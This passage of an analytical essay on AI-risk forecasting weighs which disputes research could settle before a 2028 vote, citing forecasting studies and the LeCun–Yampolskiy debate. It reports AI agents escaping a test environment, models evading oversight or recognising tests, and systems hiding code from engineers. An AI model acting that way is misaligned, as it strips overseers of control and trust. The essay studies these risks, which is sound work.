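| Partial automation speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Before strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI cannot independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics |
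| AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Not yet due |
| Most people still have jobs and the world looks much the same | Early 2029 | Not yet due |

Lorica writes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, and METR had to add much longer tasks to its own. This favours neither camp, because both expected it.

The prediction about science failed first. OpenAI's system produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, more than two years before the date in the article. The proof does not show that AI can make discoveries that require laboratory experiments. It counts against both camps, but less against the *AI 2027* camp, which said it agreed "only barely" with the group of predictions that included this one. If that camp had given an early discovery a 40% chance and its opponents 10%, the proof would favour the *AI 2027* camp by four to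 one.

METR's findings at Anthropic are a bigger challenge to *AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps had expected bottlenecks to prevent dramatic acceleration before strong AGI, but progress that is twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is close to what Anthropic defines as dramatic. Mowshowitz considers the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. According to Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and his coauthors had judged in early 2026 that events were moving about 65% as fast as that scenario predicted, and had scored the speedup of AI research at only 17%. Kokotajlo explained that the score was low mostly because they had overestimated the initial speedup, and that its growth since then had been close to what they expected.

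Narayanan and Kapoor can still cite METR's tests of judgment and the 1.4 figure for all developers. The warning sign they named, full recursive self-improvement, had not appeared by August, when Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously.

The flight-booking prediction will be harder to use. It says only that it would not be very surprising if AI still failed at such tasks at the end of 2029, so neither success nor failure would prove it wrong. The *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix these flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. These two forecasts differ clearly, but the difference can be tested only after the 2028 vote.

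## Questions that research could not settle in time

Other disputes about AI, like the one over flight booking, would still be open at a 2028 vote however much a funder spent on research. Some depend on luck or on decisions nobody has made yet. Others concern AI systems nobody has built, or the assumptions and values people bring to the evidence.

### Future choices of governments and companies

A researcher can't find out in 2027 whether Congress will limit AI training in 2029. Many of the members who would vote will not have been elected by then. Interviews with current legislators would reveal only their present intentions, which an accident, a scandal or a published forecast could change.

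Governments' choices are sometimes fairly predictable, though. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2024). Looking 25 years ahead, nuclear proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did so and 9% to those that did not. Other well-informed forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

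Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions could reproduce most of the specialists' nuclear forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. An analyst could ask similar questions about an AI lab and its rivals. But the nuclear result rests on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and a bomb programme takes years, whereas a lab can change its training plans within weeks.

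A safer approach is to forecast what would follow from each choice. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will be a nuclear power in ten years. One thinks there is a 90% chance if the state survives, but only a 20% chance that it survives. The other thinks there is a 20% chance if the state survives, and a 90% chance that it survives. Both arrive at 18% overall. North Korea did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006, so the first person's conditional forecast was far better. A government deciding how to deal with a surviving North Korea would have had little use for the overall forecasts, which were identical.

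A government with conditional forecasts may need to know very little about what others will do. Suppose an emergency-response team would reduce expected losses from 10 units to 6 if AI labs race each other, and from 3 to 2 if they slow down. If the team costs 0.5 units, it is worth having either way. If it costs 2, it is worth having when the probability of a race is above one third, since 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. The government then only has to judge whether the probability is above one third.

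### Chance events

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that ran parallel copies of a small music market, which nobody can do with the history of AI. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", each starting from zero downloads, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Differences between worlds therefore came from chance, much like differences between runs of one climate model.

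The researchers measured unpredictability by how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 points, which average 6. The average difference was larger among people who could see earlier downloads than among people who chose independently, and larger still in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners.

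AI products and safety standards might spread in a similar way if companies copy whichever gains an early lead. A careful study of two rival standards in 2027 would then show which was better, but not which would dominate in 2035. The effect could be weaker than it was for songs, since companies have more reason than teenagers to examine what they choose.

In most real settings, it is hard to tell bad luck from missing data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on 160 teams that predicted six outcomes for families with a 15-year-old child, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had about 13,000 variables on some 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that the best models explained about 20%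 of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and almost none in the other four. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so different teams tended to be wrong about the same children.

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public and international affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. A follow-up study looked for the cause by interviewing 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts:

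expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome for such people. Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More variables would reduce irreducible error, but they could make learning harder, because 10 yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations and 20 allow more than a million.

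One girl in the study, called Bella, did much worse at school than the models predicted. Her father had died after the last survey that the models could use. No analysis of data from her first nine years could have revealed his death, but a survey at 14 might have. Uncertainty is "irreducible" here only for a fixed set of measurements, and further measurement can reduce it.

There is good reason to think that research can help with chance events too. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, found that even their best model explained less than half of the variance in how widely links spread on Twitter when predicting in advance. They note that predictions generally become much more accurate once a forecaster can watch the first stage of the spread. An AI safety agency can't know in 2027 whether a serious accident will happen in 2029,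 but it could track near misses and notice a dangerous pattern in time to respond.

Forecasters can also get the odds right without being able to predict individual outcomes. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model whose predictions matched actual results almost perfectly on average but explained only about 34% of the variance.

The further ahead people look, the more events can change the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts of nuclear status and changes to national borders with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0), so lower scores are better. Their benchmark is a forecast that always gives the actual frequency of change as its probability, which nobody could have known in advance.

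| Years ahead | Nuclear status, specialists | Nuclear status, others | Nuclear status, benchmark | Borders, specialists | Borders, others | Borders, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Even at 25 years, the proliferation specialists had half the benchmark's error. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and by 25 years both groups had lost most of their advantage over the benchmark. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so 25-year forecasts about AI probably deserve less confidence than these scores suggest.

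A government can still prepare for an event when no one can know more than its odds. It can't learn now whether a war will interrupt chip production in 2035, but it can estimate a range for the probability and hold reserves. It can also pass a law that takes effect only if a specified event occurs.

### Systems far more capable than any tested

Tests show how an AI system behaves today, but people disagree about how well they predict the behavior of a far more capable successor. If that successor could permanently escape human control, researchers might not get conclusive evidence until the catastrophe had already happened.

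*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of podcast interviews, compares the views of computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that developers can build and test countermeasures as it does. People's AI assistants would block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. On this view, evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones because each new system is only a little more capable than the last one tested.

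Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of AI is impossible. Guaranteeing it would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. A system that rewrites itself may no longer match the version engineers checked, and it could store some of its code where they can't see it. People could not recover from an existential catastrophe and try again, as they can after an ordinary security failure.

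According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy would no longer differ on four points if they agreed on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Research can partly answer that question by tracking the pace of progress. Their disagreement about whether people could recover from a failure is harder to settle. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July, the company regained control and paused their training. Someone who agrees with LeCun could call this a successful recovery, but someone who agrees with Yampolskiy could reply that the agents were too weak to stop the company.

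More testing of the same kind may not settle a disagreement. Suppose four generations of models try to evade oversight in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of tests. One explanation is that better models understand their instructions better, in which case the rate should fall to 0.5% in the next generation. Another is that better models are better at judging when they would get caught, in which case attempts will become common once a model expects to succeed. Both explanations fit all four results equally well.

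Researchers might be able to test the rival theory on today's models. The theory's predictions depend on the gap in ability between a model and its overseers, which researchers can create by pairing a strong model with deliberately weakened overseers. If models behave well even when they could easily get away with misbehaving, that counts against the theory. But models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes this test might behave well for that reason alone. A superintelligent system might also have options that today's models lack, however weak their overseers are.

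A long record without disaster is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was really 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 0.95²⁵, or 28%, so that outcome is only 3.6 times as likely if the risk was negligible. The record for AI is even weaker evidence, because most of it comes from less capable systems.

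Forecasters' records in quiet years don't show who is right about a rare disaster either. In the 1997 study, proliferation specialists gave nuclear war lower odds than other forecasters did, and so earned a better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a single nuclear war starting before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

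Developers can reduce their reliance on extrapolation by taking smaller steps. If a lab doubles training compute ten times instead of increasing it about a thousandfold in one jump, it gets nine intermediate systems to test, and it can publish its predictions for each one before training it. This protects against trends that change gradually, but not against a sudden change within one step. Labs would therefore still need containment that doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

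### Starting assumptions

Much of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study seemed to come from assumptions they brought to it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared.

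A forecast can depend on which past cases AI is compared to. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of an event as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of times it happened in n past cases. Suppose, using invented counts, that none of 100 major technologies caused human extinction, while 5 of 10 arrivals of a smarter species wiped out the species already there. The rule gives about 1% for the first comparison and 50% for the second. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on technologies gets about 6%, and someone who weights the two equally gets about 25%. Historians could correct the counts, but that wouldn't settle how much weight each comparison deserves.

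The groups also differed over theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group trusted more. Sceptics have reason to be cautious, because if each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 33% chance that all five are. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the concerned group's summary of its case began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival depends on five safeguards that each have an 80% chance of working, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. People can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether it is extinction or survival that depends on many steps.

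Researchers could test how well such arguments have worked by collecting old ones and checking what happened. Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Researchers could start a new collection with exact wording, but it would take years to produce results. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests checking whether the two groups differ in the same way in other debates. Another reader of the post argued that if the concerned group trusts long arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to.

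Two people who start with different assumptions and follow Bayes' rule, multiplying their odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, will agree in the long run if three conditions hold. Both must give the truth a probability above zero, they must agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under each possibility, and they must keep receiving independent evidence that distinguishes the possibilities.

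Evidence may bring the two groups to agreement only after the vote. If they start at their median forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, and one strong result arrives every six months, they will have seen three by mid-2028. If each result is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming, three of them raise the forecasts to 67% and 1%. Raising both above 95% would take 14 such results, or seven years. If each result is instead half as likely when a catastrophe is coming, three of them lower the forecasts to 3% and 0.015%, so reassuring evidence would close the gap in percentage points much sooner.

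People who disagree about what the evidence means may never converge, even if they begin with the same forecast. Suppose two people both give a model a 50% chance of being dangerous, and both think a safe model would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time. The first thinks a dangerous model would pass 30% of the time. The second thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time. If the model passes five independent versions of the test and both people reason correctly from their own assumptions, the probability the first person assigns to danger falls to 0.4%, while the second's rises to 57%.

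Research could still help here by studying the test instead of the model. Researchers could train some models to be dangerous, hide this from the testers and measure how often those models pass. If both people accept the experiment as a fair guide, they will have to use similar estimates of how often dangerous models pass when they interpret later results.

Tetlock and colleagues see a related problem in the long dispute over whether anyone can forecast world politics decades ahead. Neither side has stated its prior probabilities or how much particular results would change them, so either can explain away almost any finding. They propose that opponents negotiate public bets, with their reputations at stake, before the data arrive, and they expect this to produce partial agreement in many cases. Until that happens, a government should see the forecasts that follow from each starting assumption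 separately, because an average of 1% and 50% would suggest a moderate risk that neither side believes in.

### Values and definitions of catastrophe

Two people can agree on every forecast about AI and still want different policies. Suppose both put the risk of extinction at 1%, and a precaution that would prevent it means giving up 5 units of value. One counts only people alive today and values the loss at 100 units, so the precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. The other also counts future generations and values the loss at 10,000 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.05%. No experiment can show which person is right about how much future generations should count.

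Definitions cause a related problem. A disaster that killed half of humanity within five years would count as a catastrophe in LEAP's survey, but not as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study unless civilisation also collapsed for at least a million years. Evidence can show how likely each event is, but people have to choose which one a law should aim to prevent.

Values may explain less of the present dispute than one might expect. An early version of *Why They Disagree*, released by the business school INSEAD, found no significant moral disagreement about existential risk or jobs. The September 2026 revision covers episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Koçak and colleagues used three language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI and the premises behind each. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about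 196.

The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for the premises on which the two clashed. They labeled a clash a "root" if it would remain after the speakers settled their other differences. The expected shares in the table assume that speakers clash over each type of premise in proportion to how often they use it.

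| Type of premise | Existential risk, share of roots | Existential risk, expected | Jobs, share of roots | Jobs, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Disagreement about existential risk centred on causal claims and forecasts. Twelve speakers made a leading pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten made the optimistic argument that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute as one between design and emergence, that is, over whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can foresee or a process that will surprise them.

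In debates about AI companions, 33% of disagreements were about values, compared with an expected 26%, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who argued that conversational AI reduces loneliness, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not disagree about the measured reductions. Huberman thinks human contact is better, so another study of loneliness would probably not change his view.

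The low figure for existential risk has limitations. The language models had to infer the 42.5% of value premises that speakers left unstated. The 9,182 pairs also came from only 193 conclusions, by guests on one podcast. Most importantly, the guests were mainly arguing about how large the risk is. Nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, but a debate about how much economic growth or personal freedom to give up to prevent it might reveal much more disagreement about values.

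Research can still separate differences in values from differences in wording. If two people give different forecasts for "catastrophe", an interviewer can list specific outcomes, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, extinction, or a permanent loss of political freedom, and ask both people to give the probability of each. If their answers match, they didn't disagree about the facts. Surveys can also measure what the public values, but they can't show what it ought to value. Legislators then have to bargain over the remaining differences and vote.

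### What a delay would change

Some of these questions have no answer to discover before the decision, because the event is still undecided or the question is about values. Others already have an answer, or would after a feasible experiment, but the evidence will arrive too late. Postponing a vote helps most with this second group. For example, a two-year study that starts in mid-2027 would finish too late for a vote in mid-2028 but would inform one in 2031.

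| Question | What would settle it | Vote in mid-2028 | Vote in mid-2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will research keep accelerating for several more generations of models? | Building and testing them | Partly known | Probably known |
| Who will win the US presidential election of November 2028? | The election | Unknown | Known |
| Will a war interrupt chip production in 2035? | Waiting until 2035 | Unknown | Unknown |
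| Would a superintelligent system stay under control? | Possibly only building one | Unknown | Unknown unless someone has built one |
| How much should future generations count? | No observation | Open | Open |

The election shows that a delay can also help with questions that nobody could have answered in 2028, because by 2031 the choice will have been made and people will know what it was. But a delay can make other facts uncertain again. For example, a lab's promise may expire, or a new government may reverse a policy that had seemed settled.

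What people delay also matters. If a legislature postpones its vote while labs keep developing models, it will have better evidence about the models of 2028 but will have to regulate those of 2031. Experiments may lag behind the newest models as much as before, and someone may build a superintelligent system before the legislature votes. If labs instead postpone more capable models, researchers can finish studying the existing ones before the next generation replaces them. Neither delay would provide direct evidence about systems that haven't been built.

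A funder or legislature can compare the value of waiting with the expected loss it adds. In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 5 units, learning whether the sceptics' or the concerned group's estimate was right was worth 2.44 units. If postponing the vote by a year gave a 50% chance of learning this, the delay would be worth 1.22 units. If going without the precaution for that year added more than 1.22 units to the expected loss, the legislature should vote now.
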